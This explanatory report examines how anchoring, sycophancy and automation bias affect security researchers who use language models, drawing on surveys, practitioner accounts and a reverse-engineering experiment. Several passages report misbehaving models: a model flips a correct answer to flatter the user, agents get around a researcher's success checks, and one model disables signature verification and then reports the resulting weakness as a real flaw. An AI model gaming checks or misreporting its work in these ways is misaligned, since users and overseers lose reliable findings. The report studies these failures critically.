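# Anchoring, sycophancy and automation bias among expert security researchers using AI

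## How vulnerability researchers use models, and three ways to be misled

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets an attacker do something its makers meant to prevent, such as reading private data or taking over the machine. Vulnerability researchers look for these flaws by reading, testing or reverse engineering programs. Reverse engineering means working out what a program does from its compiled form, usually with a decompiler, which turns that form back into readable code. Many of these researchers now use large language models in their work. Bugcrowd's *Inside the Mind of a Hacker 2026* (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 hackers on the company's own bug-hunting platform, and 82% said they use AI in their work.

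A model's answers are fluent whether they are right or wrong, and a wrong one can mislead its reader in three ways. Anchoring occurs when the first answer or description a person sees pulls their later judgment toward it. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with what the user believes or wants, at the expense of accuracy. Automation bias means following automated advice with too little checking. Skilled researchers can read the code for themselves, but whether this protects them depends a good deal on how they work in practice.

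### The work, and where a model enters it

Vulnerability research starts with a hypothesis. In *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes*, Votipka, Rabin and colleagues (2019) watched 16 experienced reverse engineers re-create a recent job. The engineers skimmed the program for an overview, chose parts to examine more closely, and then ran small experiments to answer specific questions. One of the study's examples is a call to `strcpy`, a C function that copies text without checking whether it fits. Someone who spots the call may suspect a buffer overflow, a write past the end of the memory set aside for the text. This suspicion is a finding, meaning a claim, not yet confirmed or refuted, that a particular piece of code contains a vulnerability. To test it, the researcher has to work out whether an attacker can send text of any length to that call.

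This tracing can be laborious, and it often finds no vulnerability. One participant suspected that a program could read memory before anything had been written to it. He followed each path through the function that was supposed to write to it. Two paths wrote the value. The other two skipped the write but returned an error code, and the calling function shut the program down whenever it received that code. The suspicion was therefore a false positive, a finding that turns out not to be a real vulnerability. The deciding fact was in a different function from the one that had looked wrong.

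Thirteen of the 16 also tested their ideas by running the program. Vulnerability researchers usually run such tests to produce a proof of concept, an input or program that triggers the suspected flaw. They then assess the flaw's severity, which depends on who can trigger it and what that person gains. A password leak matters much less if only an employee who already has those passwords can trigger it.

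Researchers now use models at each of these points. Basque, Doria and colleagues surveyed 153 practitioners for *Decompiling the Synergy* and found that they most often used models to summarise functions, and less often to rename variables or point out vulnerabilities. Even renaming a variable can introduce a claim about the code. If a model changes a decompiled variable's name from `v3` to `validated_len`, the new name implies to everyone who opens the code afterwards that something validated the length.

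Other researchers delegate judgment to models. GitHub's Security Lab uses them to triage security alerts, separating the real ones from the false. The lab attributes its success partly to very strict instructions. GitHub's *How to scan for vulnerabilities* warns that with looser instructions, the model may invent facts and raise more false positives.

The furthest step is to let the model propose the flaws. Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues (2026), in *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough*, did this with agents, models that use tools and work through many steps on their own. The results were impressive. In the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that people have tested heavily for years, the team found around 200 distinct crashes, and more than 20 of the bugs now have entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Yet when the same team turned Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.8 on Windows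 drivers, most of the flaws that the agents proposed were false positives, and a person still had to sort through them. Some proposals ignored a length check that sat one function further on. (These were general-purpose models, and Bajaj and colleagues note that models more specialised in security exist.)

Some of the false positives in that work would have been hard to catch by reading. In one device's firmware, an agent reported that the Bluetooth encryption keys were blank, and the code did contain blank keys. Only a capture of the device's radio traffic showed that the device never ran that code. In a web application, an agent correctly reported that one user could see another's data, but the business had intended this.

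Researchers could once judge roughly which claims deserved this much work by how clear and well organised the bug report was, because such reports tended to come from people who had done a careful analysis. Ding, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment*, argue that models have made this guide less reliable, because anyone can now produce a report in the right form. The reader has to reconstruct the reasoning to find out whether the writer did any analysis.

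### One function, three mistakes

The following C code is invented. The function `store` copies `n` bytes into a buffer that holds 64, and two other functions call it.

```c
void store(const char *src, size_t n) {
    char buf[64];
    memcpy(buf, src, n);        /* nothing here limits n */
    use(buf);
}

void first_caller(packet *p) {
    if (p->len <= 64)
        store(p->data, p->len);
}

void second_caller(packet *p) {
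    store(p->data, p->len);     /* no check */
}
```

An attacker who can send a packet to `second_caller` can overflow the buffer. A researcher asks a model about `store`, and the model answers that the callers validate `n`. The answer is a realistic error because it is half true.

The first way to be misled is **anchoring**, which here comes from reading the model's summary before any code. The researcher does check the summary. She opens `first_caller`, finds the test against 64, sees that it matches what she has just read, and moves on without opening `second_caller`. If she had seen the bare `memcpy` first, she would naturally have asked who calls the function, and there are two callers. Having read the summary, she asked instead whether the callers validate `n`, and one example seemed to be enough.

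A misleading description can come from a code comment as well as from a model. Bajaj and colleagues found a flaw in XNU, the core of Apple's operating systems, directly below a comment explaining that the program should reuse a certain buffer if it was large enough, but the code tested for the opposite. The flaw shipped in September 2023 and Apple fixed it in March 2026. The source code was public throughout. Nobody has shown that the comment reassured its readers, but it's the kind of place to look for anchoring.

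When the judgment is a number, such as a severity score, there is a standard measure of how far advice moves a person. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, a study of pathologists, give it as:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose a researcher would score a flaw at 9 out of 10, the model suggests 5, and the researcher settles on 7. The weight given to the model's advice is (7 − 9)/(5 − 9), or 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues note that moving halfway is generally reasonable when the advice is well meant and independent of one's own estimate, and that people on average move only about 30% of the way. A weight above zero therefore doesn't prove bias. It is an error when the researcher gives the advice more weight than it deserves.

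**Sycophancy** can mislead a researcher who already has a guess. He tells the model that he thinks `store` overflows, and the model agrees. He takes this for a second opinion, but a sycophantic model might have agreed just as readily if he had guessed that the function was safe. When he asks "are you sure?", the model apologises and answers that the callers validate `n` after all. He has offered no new evidence. His suspicion was correct, and he now has a reason to drop it. The fault is in the model, and his skill at reading C doesn't affect it, though it may help him notice.

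His two messages also seem to affect the model through different mechanisms. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) found that when a user states an opinion, a small set of attention heads, components that carry information from one part of the text to another, picks up the opinion early and biases the answer. When the user pushes back without giving a reason, as in "Are you sure?", a different set of heads suppresses the model's original correct answer. In the experiments of *Not One Belief* (2026), this kind of pushback overturned correct answers but did not fix wrong ones.

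Sycophancy and anchoring are easy to confuse, partly because a model can be subject to both. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026), which tests models as vulnerability detectors, distinguishes them by their triggers. Sycophancy requires the user to have stated a belief, whereas a model can anchor on an earlier report from another tool even when the user has expressed no view.

**Automation bias**, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it, is relying too much on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. For example, a researcher reads that the callers validate `n` and crosses `store` off the list without opening either caller. Earlier research studied the bias in cockpits and control rooms. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow a wrong directive without verifying it or in spite of other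 evidence, from errors of omission, in which they fail to notice a problem because the automated aid did not detect it.

Errors of commission and omission can both cause missed bugs, and errors of commission can also cause false alarms. The researcher who crosses `store` off the list misses a real vulnerability by commission, because she acted on a wrong claim. She would also err by commission if the model reported an overflow in a function whose callers all check the length and she filed the report unread. An error of omission could occur if she asked the model to list every suspicious function in the program and it left out `store`. She might then work through the list carefully and never look at `store`.

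The boundaries are partly a matter of convention. Rosbach and colleagues note that some authors treat anchoring on a machine's advice as one facet of automation bias. The distinction is still useful here because the anchored researcher did check, but in the wrong place, and telling her to check more would not obviously have helped. One mistake can also lead to another. For example, a model repeats a researcher's hunch, the hunch goes into the notes as an established fact, and a colleague who reads the notes first never tests it.

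### Following the model and rejecting it

All three routes can lead a person to accept a false claim. People can also reject a true claim, and a researcher who has reviewed a hundred false positives may be especially prone to doing so. For a single claim about `store`, there are four cases.

| | Researcher follows the model | Researcher rejects the model |
|---|---|---|
| **Model right:** "the second caller does not check `n`" | Pursues a real vulnerability | Drops a real vulnerability (underreliance) |
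| **Model wrong:** "the callers validate `n`" | Drops a real vulnerability (overreliance) | Opens the second caller and keeps the finding |

Overreliance is following the model when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. As rates:

overreliance = P(follow | model wrong)

underreliance = P(reject | model right)

The bar means "given that", so each rate has its own denominator. If a model is wrong about 20 findings out of 100 and the researcher agrees with it on 5 of those 20, overreliance is 5/20, or 25%, regardless of the other 80.

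Both rates describe what people do. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes overreliance, which is a behaviour, from trust, which is a state of mind. Its example of overreliance is a programmer who accepts insecure code from a model despite having the expertise to do otherwise. Someone can distrust a model and still follow it when tired or rushed.

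Many studies report neither rate. They report how often people got the right answer with the model's help, and that figure mixes the two. Suppose that each finding is either real or false, so that rejecting a wrong verdict means reaching the right one. Write *r* for the share of verdicts the model gets right, *O* for overreliance and *U* for underreliance. Then:

average accuracy = *r*(1 − *U*) + (1 − *r*)(1 − *O*)

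Suppose a model is right about 80 of 100 findings. A researcher who always follows it has an overreliance of 100%, an underreliance of zero and a score of 80. A second researcher catches all 20 of the model's errors but also rejects 20 of its 80 correct verdicts. Her overreliance is zero and her underreliance is 25%, but she also scores 80. You can't tell from the score which researcher needs to check the model more and which needs to trust it more.

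Skitka's report contains a real case of an average hiding a problem. Eighty students, some with an automated monitoring aid, responded to 100 events in a simulated flight task. The aid gave correct prompts for 88 events, stayed silent on six and gave wrong prompts on six. The students who had it knew that it was fallible and that their gauges were always accurate. They averaged 88.67 correct responses, compared with 83.68 for the unaided students. But they missed an average of 2.44 of the six events on which the aid was silent, compared with 0.18 for the unaided students, and followed 3.92 of its six wrong prompts. Compared with the unaided group, they made about 11 more correct responses where the aid was right and about six fewer where it was silent or wrong. Evaluators who looked only at the overall score would have seen a gain of five and recommended the aid.

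These were undergraduates doing several tasks at once, a very different situation from an expert reading code at her own pace. But the students underrated the aid, which makes the result harder to attribute to naive faith in machines. They thought its directions were about 82% reliable, when the true figure was 94%, and they still followed most of its wrong prompts. Distrust helped a little, since those who rated the aid lowest made somewhat fewer errors.

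In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on people making decisions with AI advice, selected because they tried to measure whether reliance was appropriate. Even so, only 13 measured overreliance and eight measured underreliance, while 16 reported accuracy.

The two-by-two table does not record what the person would have concluded alone. A researcher who wrongly thought `store` was safe before asking, and then read a wrong answer that agreed with her, falls in the overreliance cell even though the answer may not have changed her conclusion. The scheme in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) deals with this by collecting a decision both before and after the advice. It counts overreliance only when the person starts out right, receives wrong advice and switches.

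Having participants decide before they see the AI's recommendation gives a cleaner measurement, but it can also reduce the anchoring being measured. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) lists it among the techniques that reduce overreliance. A researcher who has to write down her own verdict on `store` first has probably asked what calls it before the model's summary can influence her. Experiments built this way may therefore understate anchoring in ordinary work, where the summary often comes first. Of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 used some version of this design. Twenty of the 22 also recruited novices, mostly laypeople and crowd workers, who had little expertise to protect them.

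## Four views on whether expertise protects

Many vulnerability researchers say their expertise keeps them from adopting a model's mistakes. Psychologists who study automation have long doubted that expertise helps much. At least one company that builds testing tools trusts neither the model nor the person reading its output, and wants every claim tested against a live system. Since early 2026, some experienced researchers have argued that models now find so many real flaws that ignoring their findings may be the bigger risk. Several people hold parts of more than one view.

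### Experts can tell a real flaw from a convincing one

One view is that expertise protects researchers because they can check a false finding against the code. Harry Sintonen, a security researcher, made this point about a machine-written report sent to curl, a widely used program for transferring data. The report cited functions that did not exist. Socket, a security company, quotes him as saying that such a report "looks convincing at a glance, especially if you're not a subject matter expert".

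James Kettle, director of research at PortSwigger, which sells web-testing software, had a similar experience with HTTP desync attacks, which he has worked on for four years. In these attacks, a malformed request makes two of a website's servers disagree about where one request ends and the next begins. In *Can AI do novel security research?*, Kettle (2026) describes asking models for new attack techniques. His first prompt mostly returned old ones, but the best of them were obscure enough that a newcomer might have thought them original. When he set agents to exploit the flaws, even the strongest models made what he recognised as a beginner's mistake. They took pipelining as evidence of a vulnerability, when it is a normal feature that lets a client send several requests over one connection.

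The most detailed first-hand account comes from the bug hunter xclow3n, in *Testing AI for Vulnerability Research*. He pointed a frontier model at a mature library for SAML, a standard that lets people log in to many services with one account. The model produced 18 findings, all stated with high confidence and backed by detailed reasoning. Seven were design choices that the maintainers had documented, four were departures from the standard that the maintainers consider intentional, three were in unreachable code, two were purely theoretical, and one was cosmetic.

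That left one finding worth reporting. The library checked only whether a host name ended with an approved domain, so `notevil.com` could pass for `evil.com`. To rule out the other 17, xclow3n had to know what the maintainers intended and what an attacker could reach. "The researcher's judgment was the difference between noise and CVEs every single time," he writes (CVEs are entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities). He says that this was his first serious attempt to use AI for such work, and that he deliberately chose some hardened targets.

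Experience can also help a researcher correct for a model's habits. In *You are the Blackboard*, Traxler (2025) describes preparing for a hacking contest with Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. She asked both to trace where the input to suspicious lines of code came from. Gemini tended to call a line safe and discourage further work on it, while Claude always left open the possibility of a flaw. Traxler played devil's advocate with both, and she credits years of experience in application security with helping her avoid false positives. She did not find the kind of flaw the contest required, but found other problems that nobody had identified before.

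The bug bounty platform YesWeHack goes further, saying in *'AI a force multiplier not a replacement', small vs large models* (2026) that skilled hackers with AI are far better than non-experts with AI, and that non-experts with AI are worse than nothing. YesWeHack makes money by connecting companies with human hackers, so one would expect it to hold this view.

*Software Vulnerability Management in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Kholoosi, Le and Babar, 2026) gives some idea of how common expert checking is. It surveyed 60 security practitioners in 27 countries between March and May 2025. Of the 51 who had used AI tools for vulnerability management, 80% treated the output as a recommendation that a person still had to review, and only 6% let the tools make decisions with minimal oversight. One respondent wrote, "Almost everything that is AI-generated must be scrupulously fact-checked."

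Respondents meant very different things by checking. One tries to reproduce each suspected exploit in a sandbox, an isolated test system. Another relies on intuition, saying "if it makes sense to me, I trust it in some limited way". Both are experts, but the second check is much weaker because a fluent wrong answer also makes sense.

The survey by Kholoosi and colleagues shows what practitioners say they do; it did not ask them to judge any findings. The researchers recruited everyone through one freelancing site and discarded three responses that they suspected a chatbot had written. They conclude that trust stays at a sensible level because of organisational safeguards, such as mandatory peer review, rather than individual caution.

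Daniel Stenberg's experience leading curl suggests that expertise in a piece of software may not protect against false reports about it. At the FOSDEM conference in 2026, LWN reported, he admitted that he had "wasted far too much time" on an early machine-written report that made a false claim, because he was "a little bit inexperienced back then". He had run curl for more than two decades and knew it as well as anyone, so he seems to have meant inexperience with machine-written reports.

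### Knowledge does not direct attention

The classic statement of the opposing view is *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of research on how people work with automated aids. Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, occurs in teams as well as individuals, and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". They attribute much of the problem to attention. People monitor an automated system less closely when other tasks compete for their attention, and simple practice does not prevent this.

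For the invented function `store` from the previous section, this argument implies that a researcher's knowledge of C determines how she interprets `second_caller` once she is looking at it, but has much less influence on whether she opens it. That depends on what seems to need checking, and if she has read in a summary that the callers validate `n`, whether they do already seems settled.

If this is right, the skills that xclow3n and Traxler describe are real but are used too late. Both rejected findings that they had stopped to examine, but a reassuring answer gives a researcher no reason to examine it. If she wrongly accepts one, her account of the work won't mention the mistake, because she can only describe those she caught. Traxler noticed Gemini discouraging further investigation and resisted it, but no one can count the times it succeeded.

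Omissions are just as hard to see without a full list of the flaws. Include Security's *Web App Pentesting in the AI Era* (2026) describes a test on an unpublished web application that the company uses to screen job applicants and whose vulnerabilities the tester already knew. Given two simple prompts, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, found real flaws and reported no false positives, but it found too few flaws to pass the company's hiring test. A reader without the list would have seen an accurate report and might reasonably have trusted it.

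There are good reasons not to apply Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion directly to vulnerability research. Their review predates modern language models by more than a decade. They describe complacency that arises when people juggle several tasks, whereas a reverse engineer may spend a whole day on one function. Someone clearing a queue of two hundred alerts is closer to the conditions they describe. Their claim is also easy to overstate, because finding a bias in experts does not show that it is as strong in them as in novices. Their own model includes the characteristics of the person as a factor, alongside those of the situation and the machine.

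### Only a test settles the matter

XBOW, which sells automated security testing, wants protection that doesn't depend on a careful reader. A heading in its *Why LLMs Hallucinate Vulnerabilities* reads, "Hypotheses are useful but conclusions are dangerous." The company argues that a model can reason about what usually happens in a certain kind of code, but that this doesn't show what happened in the system being tested. It therefore wants a suspected flaw to remain a hypothesis until something other than the model has shown its effect.

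XBOW's example is Z-Push, an open-source server that syncs email and calendars with phones. An agent suspected SQL injection, a flaw that lets an attacker's text run as a database command, because the server's responses resembled those in known cases. Separate software then sent carefully timed requests, compared the results with those for harmless input, and reported the flaw only when the timing difference was consistent. The company writes that without this step, nobody could have distinguished the agent's suspicion from a false positive.

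XBOW also maintains that a smarter model would still need outside validation, because even a perfect reasoner has no direct access to the facts. This seems too strong for agents that can run the program and read the result. Kettle's experience with agents that ran their own tests is a better argument for keeping the verdict away from the model. The agents at first found ways around his checks, for instance by supplying a description of the victim's response that actually matched the attacker's. He gave the decision about success to fixed code that the agents could not change, blocked the workarounds, and eventually got no false positives.

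Xclow3n found that the model sometimes switched off signature verification "for testing", or wrote a test program that left out a check the real library performs, and then reported the resulting weakness as a flaw in the library. A proof of concept built this way runs, but it doesn't show that the real library is vulnerable. Xclow3n caught these cases by reviewing everything, so his protection depended on both the test and his knowledge of which checks it had to keep.

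A successful test may also leave open whether the reported behavior is a flaw. Bajaj and colleagues' agent, for example, correctly reported data access that the business had intended. Failed tests are even harder to interpret. The survey respondent who uses a sandbox counts any exploit he can't reproduce as a false positive, which will discard real flaws that are hard to trigger. Kettle also warns that an overly specific test will find only the kinds of flaw its designer expected.

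### The models are right often enough that distrust is expensive

So far the danger has mostly been that researchers will believe a model when it is wrong. Thomas Ptacek, who spent 15 years finding and exploiting vulnerabilities for a living, expects a larger change in how the research is done. "The new models find real stuff," he writes in *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* (March 2026). He predicts that a substantial share of serious vulnerability research, perhaps most of it, will soon consist of pointing an agent at source code and asking it to find flaws.

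Ptacek's reasons concern the nature of the work. A model has already absorbed enormous amounts of source code and the documented classes of bug. Finding a vulnerability is largely a matter of matching those patterns and working out whether an attacker can reach the code. An exploit either works or fails, so an agent can keep trying, and boredom won't stop it. In Ptacek's estimate, researchers used to spend only about a fifth of their time on computer science and the rest on huge, slow puzzles of this kind.

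Ptacek's main example is a procedure used by Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, which makes Claude. Carlini gives Claude the same short prompt for every source file in a project and collects the vulnerability reports. He then gives each report back to Claude to verify that the flaw is exploitable. Ptacek puts the success rate at "almost 100%" but does not explain how anyone counted the successes. If the figure holds up across many projects, it would weaken XBOW's position, because the model itself filtered the reports.

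Ptacek doesn't go as far as telling researchers to defer to models, but one can infer a case for deference from his claim. If most of a model's findings are real, someone who rejects them by default will discard more real flaws than false ones. He also has evidence that human judgment was leaving gaps, because some of the researchers he spoke to had run simple agents over their old targets and found serious vulnerabilities they had missed.

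Maintainers' experience of handling the reports has shifted in the same direction, though unevenly. In his 2024 blog post *The I in LLM stands for intelligence*, Stenberg wrote that he had yet to see a good example of AI finding security problems in a productive way. Later, a batch of AI-generated reports led to 50 fixes in curl. "This is new," he told the Swedish news site etn.se, because the project's established tools had missed these problems. But at FOSDEM he also said that the share of security reports describing a real flaw had fallen from about one in six to one in 20 or 30.

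By August 2026, the proportion at another project looked very different. Willison (2026), a developer whose weblog follows AI security research, quotes Nick Craig-Wood, the maintainer of the file-copying program rclone. The project received about 20 security disclosures in its first ten years and more than 40 in one month of summer 2026. Craig-Wood says about 75% of them contain "a nugget of something which needs looking at". This is a looser standard than a confirmed vulnerability, but a maintainer who ignored such reports would be taking a serious risk. Craig-Wood still has to check them all, which he says takes a huge amount of time even with AI tools.

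The security writer Jericho replied to Ptacek within a week in *Vulnerability Research Isn’t Cooked; It’s Burned Beyond Recognition*, which accepts the direction of the forecast but disputes its speed. He doubts that simple prompts are enough and believes the impressive results require considerable time preparing a model for one specific task. When he tried a simple version of Carlini's procedure with ChatGPT a couple of years earlier, every vulnerability it reported was false, and some were in files that did not exist. Ptacek's contacts saw more validated reports, but Jericho points to others who saw "waves of absolute slop". He thinks research that "doesn't need to be triple-checked" is still to come.

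His ChatGPT test is weak evidence about current models, and the simple prompts in Include Security's account gave no false positives. He also notes that AI software is full of vulnerabilities, with 265 disclosed in the agent program OpenClaw in 69 days, but this doesn't affect whether a model's findings are correct. The objection about slop is stronger, because a model's accuracy depends heavily on which code it examines. Xclow3n's method produced 18 findings in the mature SAML library, only one of which was a reportable flaw. In another SAML library, which had received no focused security review, it found 14 confirmed vulnerabilities in 20 minutes.

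Even enthusiasts usually think expertise still matters. One researcher whom Ptacek consulted expects agents to find flaws nearly everywhere, but only by varying known techniques, and points out that many techniques remain undocumented. In September 2026 the security firm Calif demonstrated a worm that spreads through WeChat calls. In a statement that Willison quotes, the firm said AI could already do most of the work, while its own team "provided the judgment about what to target and how to test it safely". This judgment is different from the ability to spot a false finding, and someone could be good at it and still accept a wrong summary of a function.

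### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement comes down to six questions that evidence can address.

- Do experts reject false findings more reliably than people with less experience? Practitioners say that they do, but their accounts leave out the errors they never noticed. A fair test needs findings whose truth someone has established in advance.
- Does a first account narrow the search? If researchers who have read a model's summary go on to look in fewer places, their knowledge of code can protect them only in the places where they still look.
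- Do explanations help? An explanation can name a caller or a length check for the expert to verify. But xclow3n's 17 worthless findings came with detailed reasoning too. To protect anyone, explanations have to make wrong claims easier to reject without making right ones harder to accept.
- Does a model's agreement carry information? The agreement of a sycophantic model may be worth nothing, even if the same model is accurate when nobody has offered it a hunch.
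- Do proofs settle enough? XBOW's approach works best if researchers can build a sound test for most of the claims that matter. The more often a test misrepresents the real system, or shows behaviour that its owner intended, the more they will need an expert anyway.
- How often is the model right, on this kind of code and with this kind of user? When one finding in 18 is worth reporting, a habit of disbelief costs little and saves a great deal of work. When three in four deserve attention, the same habit leaves real vulnerabilities unfixed.

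## What happened when reverse engineers worked with a model

After surveying practitioners, Basque and colleagues ran the experiment that comes closest to testing whether expertise protects a researcher from a model's mistakes. In 2024 and 2025, 48 people each reverse engineered two programs, one with a language model and one without. Half called themselves experts and half novices. The team recorded 109 hours of their work, down to individual clicks. The study won a distinguished paper award at NDSS, a security conference, in February 2026.

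The participants used GPT-4o and other models of its generation, so results that depend on the models' ability are out of date. Results about how people treated the models' answers may have held up better.

### Two programs and a score

The researchers recruited participants through their personal and professional contacts, including students, academics and staff of six security companies. Experts reported an average of six years of reverse engineering experience, and novices reported two. Everyone worked in IDA Pro, a widely used decompiler, and had access to the model for one of the two programs, chosen at random. On that program, participants could right-click a function and have the model summarise it, suggest names, recognise a standard algorithm or look for vulnerabilities. They could also ask other questions in a chat box.

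Both programs imitate the puzzles in hacking contests, where players must find a way to read a secret file called the flag. Each has 26 functions. The first, RPC, is a server that takes commands from remote clients. To solve it, a player has to find the administrator's name in the code and notice that the program generates a secret from the clock, which makes the secret guessable. The second, Secrets, is an encrypted file manager. Its `show` command displays a file from another user's folder if the player types `../admin/.shadow`. The player can then use the file's contents to work out the administrator's key by trying every value of two bytes.

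Basque and colleagues did not let participants run either program, and they discarded the work of one who did. A participant who doubted the model could therefore only read further. This restriction is unusual, since most of the reverse engineers that Votipka and colleagues watched ran the code to test their ideas.

At the end, each participant wrote an explanation of how to get the flag. Two researchers scored it independently from 0 to 8, with one point for each of seven facts about the program and one for a fully correct solution. They agreed on 98% of the points. To take account of speed, they also calculated a rate:

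understanding rate = understanding score / minutes spent

Someone who earns 4 points in 40 minutes has a rate of 0.10 points per minute, and so ranks above someone who earns all 8 points in 100 minutes, a rate of 0.08. For vulnerability research, the second person may deserve the higher rank, because the 4 points the first person missed may include the vulnerability.

The score also favours knowledge that models of that generation were good at supplying. Three of the eight points on RPC, and two of the eight on Secrets, were for naming standard algorithms. In their conference talk, Basque and colleagues showed a decompiled function full of bit shifts and unexplained constants, next to a one-sentence summary identifying it as TEA, a published encryption algorithm. A novice who copied the name into the explanation earned a point. The scoring did not directly penalise false statements, although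 a participant who relied on one would presumably lose the point for a fully correct solution.

### Novices gained and experts mostly did not

With the model's help, novices' average rate rose by about 98%, from 0.04 to 0.07 points per minute (rounded). Experts' average rose only slightly, and the change was not statistically significant. Experts still used the model, sending it 728 queries to the novices' 789.

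(Basque and colleagues also give the novices' unaided rate as 0.06, which would make the rise much smaller. The scores that accompany this figure, 4.79 for experts and 3.12 for novices, equal the averages over all sessions, so the 0.06 probably mixes aided and unaided work.)

The study included 24 experts, too few to rule out a modest benefit or a modest harm from using the model. In *Humans vs. Machines* (2026), Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, several of whom worked on the first study, write that "a difference test cannot show that two groups are the same". The finding that novices with a model reached expert levels has the same weakness, because it rests on the absence of a significant difference between the groups. Basque and colleagues also don't report a test of whether novices gained more than experts did.

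Still, the pattern is plausible and has some support elsewhere. In *ALT4Decompile* (2025), 12 people rated decompiled code that a model had made easier to read. Those with only basic knowledge benefited most, and professionals with more than four years' experience gave lower ratings. The paper's explanation is that professionals can already read a decompiler's raw output. Ratings are a weak measure, but an expert who recognises TEA on sight, for example, has little use for a model that can identify it.

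The timings for individual functions fit this explanation. Experts with the model were at least 2.4 times as fast on four functions, all of which implemented standard algorithms such as Base64 decoding. On two functions written specially for the study, experts with the model were slower by at least 314% on average, and they went back to one of them, a request handler, far more often. EURECOM, a French research institute where one of the researchers works, says that experts often spent the time they saved on this unfamiliar code. The timings fit that account, but they would also fit if the model had described the unfamiliar code badly and experts had needed to work out what was true.

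The novices' results varied widely. Basque and colleagues ranked all participants by points per minute on the program they analyzed with the model. Five of the top ten and nine of the bottom ten were novices. The top ten averaged 0.17 and the bottom ten 0.02, although the two groups did not differ significantly in how often they queried the model. So access to a model did not turn novices into experts, even under a scoring system that favors naming algorithms.

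Some evidence also suggests that expertise directed attention, which one would not expect from the psychologists' argument. One long function in Secrets lists files and has no bearing on the solution. Novices revisited it much more than experts did, and Basque and colleagues take this as a sign that skill kept the experts from wasting time there. The experts apparently saw that they could leave this function alone, but it is harder to see the need to open `second_caller` after a reassuring summary.

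The study's finding on how much the model helped is its most dated part. Doria and colleagues found that by October 2026, the best agents working alone understood both programs about as well as the ten strongest participants. An expert using one of those agents today might gain much more than the study's experts gained from GPT-4o.

### Three overflows that did not exist

Three participants wrongly wrote in their explanations of RPC that the program contained a buffer overflow. Each had asked the model to look for vulnerabilities in a different function, and each time the model had suggested the overflow. According to the paper, the participants spent at least 231% more time than average on these functions, though the talk describes the 231% as a slowdown in the understanding rate. Basque and colleagues added in the talk that all three submitted an incorrect solution early. Besides wasting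 effort, the false positives may have led the participants to miss the real flaw, because they stopped looking before they had solved the program.

Basque and colleagues do not say in the paper whether any of the three were experts. They write in the introduction only that false claims by the model harmed experts "in some cases", mainly when the experts were looking for vulnerabilities. This suggests that at least one of the three was an expert. EURECOM made a much stronger claim in a December 2025 post, writing that experts "frequently followed the lead" when the model invented a vulnerability and were among the people most affected. The published results can't support "frequently", because they include only three recorded cases and no breakdown by expertise.

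The post also says that the model's suggestions led participants to pursue false hypotheses in about 20% of sessions. In the paper, the 20% is the share of explanations that contained any misunderstanding of the program (20 of 96). Ten of these came from people who had the model. The other ten came from people who did not, so the model can't have caused those.

This even split is good evidence that the model didn't simply make people more error-prone. Unaided reverse engineers misread code too. The model may instead have changed the type of error, since only people who had it described something that wasn't there. But there were only three such cases, and if they had fallen at random among the 96 explanations, all three would have been on the aided side about one time in eight. The model's role is convincing because the researchers could trace each overflow back to a suggestion it had made.

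Other participants rejected the model's false claims. One expert, E22, wrote, "It said there was a UAF, but it's not." (A UAF, or use after free, is a flaw in which a program keeps using memory it has already given back.) Another expert, E10, called ChatGPT a game changer for understanding code but "not good for finding complex vulnerabilities". N15, a novice, said that without the model "I would not have understood the binary half as well", but tried the vulnerability feature and decided it would be better to search by hand.

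Measuring protection requires knowing how many false claims each group saw. The talk reports three hallucinations, or invented claims, among 1,517 responses, which is well under 1%. That can't be the model's full error rate, because it leaves out the claim E22 rejected, and most of the responses were summaries or names. Participants used the vulnerability feature only 34 times. Nobody has published how many of those 34 answers were wrong, and the overreliance rate depends almost entirely on that number. If the only wrong answers were the three overflows and the one E22 rejected, participants followed three of four, or 75%. If half of the 34 were wrong, they followed three of 17, or about 18%. A rate of 75% would be alarming and 18% fairly reassuring, but neither could be broken down by experts and novices.

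The design of the feature probably made false positives more likely. The researchers built it into DAILA, a decompiler plugin, where the menu lists it as "Find potential vulnerabilities in a function". When a participant used it, the plugin sent the model only the decompiled text of that function. A model that receives only `store` from the invented example can detect an unchecked copy, but it cannot tell whether the callers limit `n`. An expert would know to look at the callers. A current agent can open them itself, so this source of error should have become less common.

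People who used the vulnerability feature more tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of −0.35. Basque and colleagues conclude that asking for vulnerabilities frequently made people perform worse. The three overflows show one way this could happen. But the experiment only assigned the model at random, and participants chose which features to use, so struggling with the task may have led people to use the feature more. Someone who has been stuck for an hour may try any feature available, whereas someone who understands the program has less reason to ask where the flaw is.

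The same problem affects the finding that repeated questions helped little. The top ten participants averaged 1.71 queries per function, and the bottom ten averaged 3.43. The bottom ten also asked roughly twice as many questions about the longer functions, and Basque and colleagues infer from this that models do worse on long code. That may well be true, but confused people ask more questions whether or not the answers are good.

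### What people thought had helped

After the experiment, 44 of the 48 participants agreed that the model had helped them understand functions faster. They included at least 20 of the 24 experts, although experts as a group showed no significant gain in their understanding rate. The experts were partly right, because they did get through the standard algorithms faster. But their impression of speed came from individual functions, and the speed didn't carry over to the program as a whole.

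Experts also overestimated several of the features. According to Basque and colleagues, participants' opinions strongly matched the measured results for only two of them. Participants rightly thought that function summaries were useful and that the vulnerability feature was harmful. The first of the four views relies heavily on practitioners' own accounts of their work, which seem to be a poor guide to how much a model helps. However, participants were better at identifying the model's most dangerous feature, which supports the view that users can tell where a model is unreliable.

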